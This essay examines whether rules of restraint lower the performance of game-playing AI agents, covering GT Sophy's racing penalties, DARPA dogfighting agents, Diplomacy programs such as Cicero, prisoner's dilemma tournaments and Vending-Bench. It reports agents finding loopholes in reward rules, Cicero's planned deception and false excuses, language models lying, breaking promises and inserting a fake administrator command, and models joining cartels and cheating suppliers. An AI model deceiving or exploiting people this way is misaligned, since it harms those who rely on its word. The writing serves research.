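1. The designers first penalised every collision, whoever caused it. The agent sometimes braked around opponents or gave way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, they trained another agent with very large penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.
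2. They next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a classifier to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, and the agent found loopholes in every version. Just over a week before its first public race, it was pushing opponents out of the way. Sony's test drivers warned that the stewards would throw it out.
3. In the remaining week they combined a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for clear faults. The penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a bump at 20 km/h cost four times as much as one at 10 km/h. At the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, a further penalty covered sideswipes on straights and most collisions in bends.

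The designers chose these weights by hand and kept them fixed during training, whereas Lagrangian training adjusts its penalties. In the final version, the agent lost reward even when another driver was at fault, which is stricter than the sport. Only this extra caution is a limit beyond the game's own rules, because avoiding a steward's penalty is already part of winning a race.

Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties by training agents without some or all of them. They raced teams of four of these agents at Sarthe against four copies of the finished GT Sophy and averaged the results over ten races. The agents were notably more aggressive with fewer penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged all of these agents much too unsportsmanlike.

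An agent's training opponents also affected its behaviour. Sony trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents and raced them against the finished GT Sophy. Agents trained only against the game's own, rather uniform computer drivers caused many collisions and earned middling scores. Agents trained against accident-prone opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were not very competitive. Agents trained against a mixture of the game's drivers and well-behaved trained agents did best on both points and conduct.

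Self-play alone would not have prepared the agent to race people either, because a human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than a copy of the agent would. If the agent then runs into the back of that car, the stewards penalise the agent.

One restriction, the penalty for leaving the track, made agents faster in Sony's solo time trials at the Maggiore track. Agents averaged 114.47 seconds a lap with the penalty and 115.07 without it, and they stayed within the track limits on 98% of laps with it and 90% without. Here too the difference must come from training, which the penalty evidently helped.

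Limits on reaction speed did not remove GT Sophy's advantage over people. It normally reacted in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 often quoted for professional athletes. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and each version still set a superhuman lap time at Maggiore, though this does not show that the delays had no effect on its performance. Acting more than ten times a second brought no substantial gain, so a cap at that rate would have made little difference.

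### The team races of 2021

Four copies of GT Sophy raced as a team against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in two events. Each event had three races, with points for finishing position and double points for the last race, at Sarthe.

| | GT Sophy | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2021 | 70 points | 86 points |
| 21 October 2021 | 104 points | 52 points |

Sony made the agent less aggressive a week before the July defeat. The more aggressive agents did not take part, and might not have been allowed to finish, so the defeat does not show how the change affected performance. The October win does not show that the agent had learned to follow the rules without losing performance, because Sony had also improved the training, enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and found better training opponents between the two events.

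The penalties in GT Sophy's training discouraged collisions but did not rule them out. At the July event, its team received two collision penalties and a warning, while the humans received one penalty. In the October race at Sarthe, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

The start at Sarthe was especially difficult because all eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a tight sequence of bends. Sony started the October race with a version of the agent that test drivers considered acceptable there, then switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. In a friendly rematch straight afterwards, the first version drove the whole race, with similar results. One rematch is not enough to detect a small loss of performance, but the more careful version was evidently still fast enough to beat these drivers.

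### From AlphaDogfight to real aircraft

The US military research agency DARPA held its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16 fighters in dogfights (close-range battles between aircraft). The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020).

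Heron's agent would turn straight towards its opponent, fire its gun and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. According to the Center for Public Integrity, pilots in training contests normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The rule prevents accidents in training and is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. A rule that seems to hurt performance in a simulator can therefore hurt it less in a real aircraft, if the simulator leaves out the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

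The tactic also worked against other programs, against which Heron's agent scored 213 kills and lost 16 times. The human pilot had watched those fights and tried to evade the head-on attacks, which kept him alive longer, but he never fired a shot.

These results do not show how much of the agent's success depended on breaking the training rules, because no version that kept its distance competed and the agent had other advantages. It knew the exact state of both aircraft, which never happens in real combat, and an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called its aim "superhuman" (Aviation Today (2020)). DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, described the contest as a "limited environment".

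The next step was to fly a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can control it. Defense News (2024) reports that the simulator agents had not learned to respect the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, or the combat training rules. For the X-62A, developers trained and tested agents to stay within the aircraft's safe range of manoeuvres and avoid hitting the ground or other aircraft. The agents also had to obey training rules, keep to weapons engagement zones and have a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

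AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. In the early tests they faced simulated adversaries, and DARPA (2023) acknowledged that the results differed somewhat from those in simulation. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot for the first time, beginning with defensive manoeuvres and building up to nose-to-nose encounters, according to The Washington Times (2024).

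The published results of these dogfights are about safety. The two aircraft often came within 2,000 feet of each other. Pilots on board the X-62A could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

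Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme for DARPA, declined to say who had won because the outcome was classified (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). The public therefore knows that an agent without these rules won in a simulator and that later agents obeyed them in the air, but not whether the later agents won. Releasing the score would not isolate the effect of the rules, because the agents had also moved from a simulator to a real aircraft.

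Results from any dogfights in 2025 do not appear to be public, and the flights disclosed in 2026 mostly tested other abilities. In April 2026, AI agents flying the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, says the aircraft follows AI commands within limits set by its users. The intercepts show that an agent can find and approach a target, but not how it would fare against an opponent trying to beat it.

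In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had also flown a modified F-16 from the standard fleet, with a pilot on board who could take back control by flipping a switch. DARPA reported no wins or losses, and said that hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range by September, and the next step was combat at longer distances.

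### Whether superhuman agents have skill to spare

GT Sophy's October victory is the best evidence that a superhuman agent can follow rules and still win. In the July time trials, its best lap at Sarthe was 1.8 seconds faster than that of Igor Fraga, a former world champion. Over a seven-lap race, that would amount to a lead of nearly 13 seconds. An agent that much faster could give way 12 times, losing one second each time, and still finish first, whereas against an equally fast opponent, giving way even once could lose the race.

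AlphaStar's ratings show the same contrast. By the standard Elo formula, the agent limited to a quarter of the usual number of actions would win about 99% of its games against the strongest built-in opponent, which had a rating of 603, but only about a third against the agent with the usual cap. The same tighter cap therefore appears to matter little against the built-in opponent and a lot against the other agent.

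J. Christian Gerdes, a referee of the GT Sophy paper, raised a related problem in the published *Peer Review File*. He pointed out that in the July results GT Sophy was so much faster than people on two of the three tracks that it stayed in front once it got there and did not need to be good at passing. He suggested racing earlier versions whose lap times matched those of the human drivers. This would also have tested the collision penalties better, because the agent could not have made up for excessive caution with speed.

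The human opponents in these contests were also restricted. The racers faced the same stewards as GT Sophy, and StarCraft players are limited by the physical abilities of their hands and by having to use a camera view. Beating them does not show that an agent could beat a program without those limits.

The closest published test is a set of races between GT Sophy and versions of it trained without some or all of the collision penalties. These versions had similar training but less reason to avoid contact. Wurman and colleagues discuss how this changed the agents' conduct, but not how many points GT Sophy lost because of the penalties. The more aggressive agents had also not trained specifically to exploit GT Sophy's caution, so even a close result would not have shown how much the penalties would hurt it against opponents that had.

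An opponent who knows that an agent will always avoid a collision can exploit that. As in the game of Chicken, a driver who is sure the other will swerve does best to stay on course. Sony's designers worried that human drivers might learn to take advantage of their early, timid agents in this way. In Gran Turismo, stewards limit the advantage by penalising drivers who force contact.

A head-on gun attack is a similar contest. If only one aircraft must stay at least 500 feet away, the other can hold its course and keep firing while the first turns aside. Unlike in racing, no steward penalises this, but the aircraft that holds its course still risks a collision or a cloud of debris.

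## Honesty and promise-keeping in Diplomacy

No rule can raise the payoff an agent can guarantee in a zero-sum game, but a rule can leave an agent better off in a general-sum game if the other players know about it, because they may change their play in ways that suit the agent. In the game below, one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

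| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever the column player does, the row player earns one point more from U than from D. The column player therefore expects U and picks L, so the row player gets 2. Now suppose a rule forbids the row player from choosing U. If the column player knows about the rule, they expect D and pick R, the best reply, so the row player gets 3, one point more than without the rule. If the rule is secret, the column player still picks L, and the row player gets 1, one point less than without the rule.

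The adaptive-opponent cost of this ban is 1, because the row player can guarantee a payoff of 2 with U but only 1 with D. This measure assumes an opponent who tries to harm the row player, so it doesn't include the gain from making the ban public.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling popularised the general argument that a player can gain by giving up options, as long as the other players believe the options are gone. Such a limit is called a commitment.

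A looser commitment can earn the row player more than a ban on U. Suppose a public cap lets the row player choose U with probability p. The column player then expects p from L and 2 − 2p from R, so it picks R whenever p is below 2/3. The row player earns 3 + p, which approaches 3.67 as p approaches 2/3. But the column player has to trust a frequency, which is harder to check than a ban.

A row player who merely promises not to play U can earn 4, the highest payoff in the table, by breaking the promise if the column player believes it and picks R. A sensible column player will therefore ignore the promise unless breaking it carries a penalty.

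### Why promises matter in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, write orders for their armies and fleets, and reveal them all at once. There are no dice, and units of equal strength block each other, so a player who wants to advance usually needs another unit's support, and that unit may belong to a rival. The rules do not require players to keep their agreements.

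If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system squares each player's number of supply centres and divides by the sum of all seven squares. The scores add up to 100%, so the average is about 14.3%. Any two players can still gain together at the expense of the other five, which makes cooperation worthwhile, but players are also tempted to stop cooperating. Researchers also use no-press Diplomacy, a version in which players can communicate only through their moves.

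### Broken agreements and sanctions

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, measured how much performance agents lose by keeping promises in a simplified form of Diplomacy with negotiation. They started with agents that had learned the version without communication from human games and reinforcement learning, then let pairs of them sign contracts through one of two protocols. A contract lists the actions that each player may take on the next turn.

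- **Mutual Proposal.** The only contract available is peace. Neither side may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it.
- **Propose-Choose.** Each agent may offer every other agent a contract that fixes all the orders both of them will give. Each agent then picks one of the contracts that involve it, and a deal exists only if both sides pick the same one.

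The agents judge a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it and estimating each side's chance of winning. In Propose-Choose, they look for deals close to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. A contract that raises both sides' chances by 4 percentage points (4 × 4 = 16) beats one that raises them by 7 and 2 (7 × 2 = 14). Balance matters because a partner with six possible allies is unlikely to choose a lopsided offer.

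When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 56% more often under the Mutual Proposal protocol. The advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The Simple Deviator signs a contract and chooses its move as if it had signed nothing. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and looks for the move that best exploits this. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

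This ratio reflects both the deviator's gain from breaking promises and the damage to the agents it betrayed. A rough estimate of how much promise-keeping lowers an agent's own win rate is possible if every game has one winner. Seven identical promise-keepers would each win a seventh of their games, or 14.3%. A lone deviator that won three times as often as each of six promise-keepers would win a third. Keeping its promises would therefore lower that agent's win rate by about 19 percentage points, against opponents that never respond to betrayal.

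The next step was to make the opponents respond. A Binary Negotiator refuses all further deals with an agent that has broken a contract with it. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make the offender lose. It normally picks the move that maximises V_i, its own estimated chance of winning. After agent j betrays it, it maximises

V_i − αV_j

for the rest of the game, where V_j is the offender's chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, so the agent cares as much about lowering the offender's chances as about raising its own.

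Refusing further deals with deviators greatly reduced their advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctions worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

An agent that punishes a contract-breaker lowers its own chance of winning. If one move would leave the Sanctioning Agent and the offender with a 20% chance each, and another would leave them with 17% and 12% respectively, the agent picks the second, giving up 3 percentage points to take 8 from the offender. The other five players share the 11 points that these two lose, although they took no part in the punishment. When nobody breaks a contract, a Sanctioning Agent plays exactly like an ordinary negotiator and loses nothing. The more agents break their contracts, the more it loses by punishing them. Kramár and colleagues found that a population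 of Sanctioning Agents was close to, but not quite at, equilibrium, so its members could have an incentive to stop punishing or to start breaking contracts themselves.

The Conditional Deviator is also a crude opponent, because it betrays a partner for even a slight advantage. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator that keeps every contract until the immediate gain from betrayal rises above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. They tuned both thresholds to maximise its win rate against six Sanctioning Agents.

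| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often the Learned Deviator won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games with a betrayal, in turns | 101 | 110 |

By the same conversion, an advantage of 1.7% raises a lone agent's win rate from 14.3% to about 14.5%. With sanctions, keeping promises therefore lowers an agent's win rate by about 0.2 percentage points, rather than by as much as 19. A rule to keep contracts would rarely change this agent's behaviour, because it would keep almost all of them anyway.

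The remaining cost comes from the end of the game, when too little time is left for players to punish a betrayal. Experienced human players also tend to keep their promises until one decisive late betrayal. Playing repeatedly against the same opponents would extend the threat of punishment beyond a single game.

### Play anchored to human behaviour

Several Diplomacy programs obeyed a different kind of limit, which kept their play close to that of people. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced the method, called piKL. It begins with an anchor policy, τ, which is a network trained to imitate human moves. The agent then chooses its own policy, π, to maximise

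expected payoff − λ × KL(π, τ)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The multiplier λ is a fixed penalty on unusual play. If Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the best policy chooses a with a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B is worth 0.05 more. The agent plays B 29% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 97% of the time when λ is 0.01. A light anchor therefore matters mainly when two moves are about equally good.

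In no-press Diplomacy, search with λ = 0.001 scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and was about 6% better at predicting human moves. With λ = 0.1, search predicted human moves as well as the imitation network and played much better.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus through self-play anchored to human play. It models the other players as a mixture of types, some of whom stay close to typical human play while others mostly pursue the best move. The researchers tested two versions against a pool of programs, and then in a 200-game tournament with one program and six people in each game.

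| Agent | Training | Score against programs | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated human play | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Self-play starting from imitated human play, no anchor | 15% | Not in the tournament |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

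Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the Diplodocus agents ranked first and third by Elo rating, BRBot sixth and DORA thirty-second. The scores against people have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer, and it also appears in games against other programs, where the standard errors are about 1 point.

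DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy and did well in the seven-player game against copies of itself, so its weakness was not a lack of skill. But cooperating players also need shared conventions, such as which moves signal friendship, and self-play can settle on conventions that no human uses. DNVI's result suggests that starting from human play is not enough, since the agent drifts away from it during training.

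An anchor limits an agent's behaviour but also gives it information about people, and most of the benefit seems to have come from the information. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its own moves with λ at only 0.0001, so it would make a move that people choose a thousand times less often than another if that move were worth just 0.0007 more. It used the anchor mainly to predict the other players and to keep its training games similar to human ones. An ideal unrestricted agent with the same knowledge of people would do at least as well. The anchor was also not a commitment, because the other players did not know which of them was the program.

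Human-like play is not necessarily honest either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. In one, Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Meta's later agent, Cicero, describes a silent game in which Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres and then repeatedly supported his units. The support served no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of peace. When he lowered his guard, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

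### Cicero's honesty rule

Cicero plays the full game and negotiates in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how its messages depend on its plans.

1. A planning algorithm based on piKL predicts what the other players will do and picks Cicero's orders for the turn. It revises the plan whenever Cicero sends or receives a message.
2. A language model writes messages that fit the planned orders, along with the orders Cicero would like the recipient to give.
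3. Filters discard messages that contradict the plan. Another filter discards messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by warning a victim of an attack.
4. When the negotiation ends, Cicero plays its latest plan.

The design therefore discouraged Cicero from lying about its own orders for the current turn, judged by its plan when it sent the message. It did not require Cicero to stick to an announced plan or to tell a player about an attack. When a message concerned later turns, the intended moves came from a model that imitated people, so Cicero had not planned to carry them out. The filters did not check everything Cicero said about itself.

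Even within this scope, enforcement was imperfect. Experts judged 93% of the agent's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board. In a test, the contradiction filter caught 65% of contradictory messages.

Cicero gave some weight to what it had said when choosing its orders. A model of human play predicted the probability of each action from the conversation and the board, and Cicero added 0.003 times the logarithm of that probability to the action's value. If the conversation made one move ten times as likely as another, Cicero would still prefer the less likely move if it was worth over about 0.007 more. The whole game is worth 1 on this scale, so Cicero's promises constrained its orders only weakly.

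Bakhtin and colleagues accepted the risk of revealing Cicero's plans because honesty made it easier to coordinate with allies. Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and came second among the 19 who played at least five games.

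These results do not show whether the honesty rule helped or hurt, since no version without it took part. Cicero also played anonymously, and its opponents did not know that they were facing a program or that it had an honesty rule. They could judge its honesty only from its behaviour during the game. Its rule was therefore closer to the secret ban in the example at the start of this section than to the public one.

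### Whether Cicero kept its word

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to, and one of its developers, Mike Lewis, said it would never intentionally backstab. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes both claims with several kinds of example from the game records.

- **Planned deception.** Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to come to England's aid against any invasion of those waters. When England believed this, Cicero let Germany know that the attack could begin.
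- **Betrayal.** Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia.
- **A false excuse.** After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The betrayals and the excuse didn't break the rule as the developers built it, because the rule didn't cover changes of plan or claims about Cicero's life outside the game. The North Sea case is harder to defend, and an ordinary player in England's position would call Cicero's promise a lie. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero had arranged the attack before it reassured England, so a change of plan can't explain it. The system compared messages with specific orders, and it may have missed this promise because the promise was about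 what Cicero would do if someone else attacked.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra describes how Cicero went silent when the filters worked as intended. If it planned to attack a player, every honest message would have revealed the attack, so the filters rejected them all. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time, probably because people often write this after a silence. The excuse was false, but the ban on stating false plans did not cover it, and many players accepted it and went on cooperating.

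Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often Cicero and people broke their commitments. They ran 24 games with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Software extracted the moves players promised in their messages and compared them with the orders they gave.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
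|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Person to a person | 1.5% |

These figures suggest that Cicero was more reliable than people, but only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, and the software missed nearly a third of the real ones. It could detect a betrayed alliance only if someone had promised a specific move. The figures support the view that Cicero seldom lied about its orders, while Park and colleagues' examples show that it could still deceive. Both findings are consistent with a rule that covered only part of what people mean by honesty.

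Players trusted Cicero less than they trusted other people. They knew that some opponents were programs, and marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Cicero changed people's planned orders in 10.9% of its attempts, while people succeeded with each other 21.1% of the time. Distrust may explain part of that difference, since honesty can't help an agent persuade opponents who don't recognise it, but Cicero's arguments may also have been less persuasive.

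People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. By their own account, 273 of the roughly 5,150 messages they sent to Cicero were lies (5.3%), compared with 45 of the roughly 2,280 they sent to other people (2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. If so, Cicero was in the same position as the agents in Kramár and colleagues' experiment that kept their contracts and never punished anyone who broke one.

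Cicero won 20 of the 24 games anyway. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Cicero's advantage seems to have come from tactics. When seven copies played each other and only three could communicate, the most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the true effect may have been zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. If Cicero gained so little from talking, a rule about what it could say would have had little effect on its results, at least against copies of itself.

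Honesty may also restrict people less than the game's reputation for deceit suggests. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang et al., 2025) analysed twelve games between people, who marked 842 of their 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. But how often players lie doesn't show how much a ban on lying would worsen their results, because one lie at the right moment can decide a game.

### Language models

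General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In June 2025, the publication Every ran games between 18 models. Its *AI Diplomacy* reports that the most successful models learned to lie and betray, that OpenAI's o3 schemed against the others, and that Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory. This evidence is anecdotal and does not measure the cost of honesty, because the models also differed in skill, and a model that prefers peace may also pass up attacks that require no deception.

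Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) ran more controlled experiments in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. In their main benchmark, the tested model plays France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score combines how long the tested model survives, how many supply centres it holds and how early it wins.

One experiment offers weak evidence that making friends can hold a player back. The two best models were o3 and Kimi-K2, and the other players liked o3 much better. In silent games, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships had made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. However, the reported p-values imply that a difference this large between the two leads would arise by chance roughly 40% of the time.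 Silence also removes every other part of negotiation, so the lead may have been narrower with negotiation because Kimi-K2 was good at it.

**Lies and apologies.** Another experiment comes closer to testing an honesty rule, because it varied the instructions given to the same model. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method to use to win them over. They ran 20 trials of each method with each of three models. Mistral-Small controlled the other players in every trial.

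Lying changed a player's stated attitude 11% of the time. A sincere apology also worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, which had almost no effect. Inserting a fake administrator's command into a message worked best, at 31%. An honest agent could have used the apology but not the lie or the fake command. As with the bluffs in Kuhn poker, how much a ban hurts performance depends on whether a permitted substitute works about as well. These results cover a single round of negotiation with one small model. They measure what players said about Turkey, not whether they stopped attacking it or whether Turkey won more territory.

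Duffy and colleagues also used a language model to identify promises and check whether the next orders kept them. They did this for four models, with eight games for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. All four models usually kept promises to stay neutral, but broke most promises to support another player's units or join an attack. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep the promises that restrict them least.

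These rates are much higher than Cicero's, but the two studies calculated them differently. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided broken commitments by all messages, most of which contain no promise, while Duffy and colleagues divided by promises and counted a failure to act as a breach. Since the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, some of the broken promises may have been mistakes. Kimi-K2 was the strongest of the four and the least reliable, but four models are too few to show that breaking promises helped it win.

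### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares one agent with and without an honesty rule against opponents that can learn about the rule and adapt to it. Kramár and colleagues come closest, because their promise-keepers and deviators used the same networks. But their agents exchanged formal contracts instead of conversation, and the Sanctioning Agents retaliated according to a fixed policy. Cicero always played with its rule, and Duffy and colleagues' persuasion test ended before lies could have consequences.

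A suitable experiment would compare three versions of the same agent. The first would be free to lie, the second would follow an honesty rule unknown to the other players, and the third would follow the same rule after the other players had learned of it and seen evidence that the agent obeyed it. Opponents would need enough games to learn which promises to trust and how to exploit an agent that cannot lie. The instructions would otherwise have to be identical, because wording can have a large effect. In Duffy and colleagues' tests, more aggressive instructions raised Devstral-Small's wins from three games in ten to nine in ten.

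Detecting a change in win rate from 14% to 18% would take about 1,300 games for each version. Duffy and colleagues paid about $250 for 20 games with o3. At that price, each version would cost around $16,000. If Diplomacy works like the game at the start of this section, the secretly honest agent should do worst and the publicly honest one best.

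## Fair dealing in repeated games and simulated markets

In Diplomacy, the threat of sanctions led learned agents to keep nearly all of their contracts until late in the game, when rivals had too little time left to punish a betrayal. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simpler game, shows how long a relationship has to last before players lose nothing by cooperating. Experiments in simulated markets test whether language models that deal fairly earn less.

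### When cooperation pays

In each round of a repeated game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual scoring, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each round, another follows with probability γ, which acts as the discount factor because it determines how much future rounds are worth now. At γ = 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average.

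Suppose the opponent cooperates until the agent defects, and from then on always defects. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates expects 3/(1 − γ) points in total. An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ 1/2

The general condition is γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff when both cooperate, and P is the payoff when both defect.

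When the discount factor γ is 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14, so a rule against defecting does not lower the agent's score against this opponent. When γ is 0.25, cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns about 5.3, so the rule lowers the score by about 1.3 points.

A milder punishment needs a higher γ to sustain cooperation. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. An agent playing against it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn, which beats steady cooperation unless γ is at least 2/3. Even a high γ doesn't guarantee cooperation, because it is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They therefore have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies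 to every earlier round.

How much a rule of restraint lowers the agent's expected total also depends on whether the rule allows retaliation. The table gives the agent's best expected total at γ = 0.9 under each of two rules and with no rule.

| Opponent | No rule | Never defect first | Never defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defects | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 | 30 |

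An unrestricted agent can guarantee itself 10 points by always defecting. An agent that may not defect first can guarantee 9, and an agent that may never defect can guarantee 0. Against an adaptive opponent, the first rule therefore lowers the guaranteed score by 1 point and the second lowers it by 10. Under either rule, the agent also scores 20 points less against an opponent that never retaliates.

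### Tournaments

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Tit for tat, entered by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score among 14 entries and a program that moved at random. The eight best programs never defected first. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. It can never outscore its opponent within a match, but it won because both sides scored well in most of its matches.

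That success depended on the other entries. Suppose a proportion p of a population plays tit for tat and the rest always defect. At γ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player averages 30p + 9(1 − p) points and a defector averages 14p + 10(1 − p), so tit for tat does better once p exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. If unconditional cooperators replace the tit-for-tat players, defectors do better at every value of p, because they earn 50 points from each cooperator.

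In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments in which language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed with classic strategies such as tit for tat. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous in hostile populations. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after a betrayal. The OpenAI result fits the right-hand column of the table, where an agent that won't retaliate gets nothing from a defector. But the models also differed in skill, so the tournaments don't show how much cooperating by itself hurts performance.

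### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the San Francisco startup Andon Labs gives a language model $500, a simulated vending machine and one year to make money. The model finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, even honest ones haggle, and customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance counts.

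In the solo version, the model deals only with simulated suppliers and customers. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can message, trade with and pay each other, but each has its own score. They know their rivals are AI agents, according to TechFeed, but they go by human names, so they can't see which model runs which machine.

The table ranks 2026 models by their average solo balance over five or six runs. Much of the information on conduct comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented a figure. The entry for Opus 4.8 comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

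| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct, solo or in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored refund claims, joined cartels and broke agreements |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds and joined cartels |
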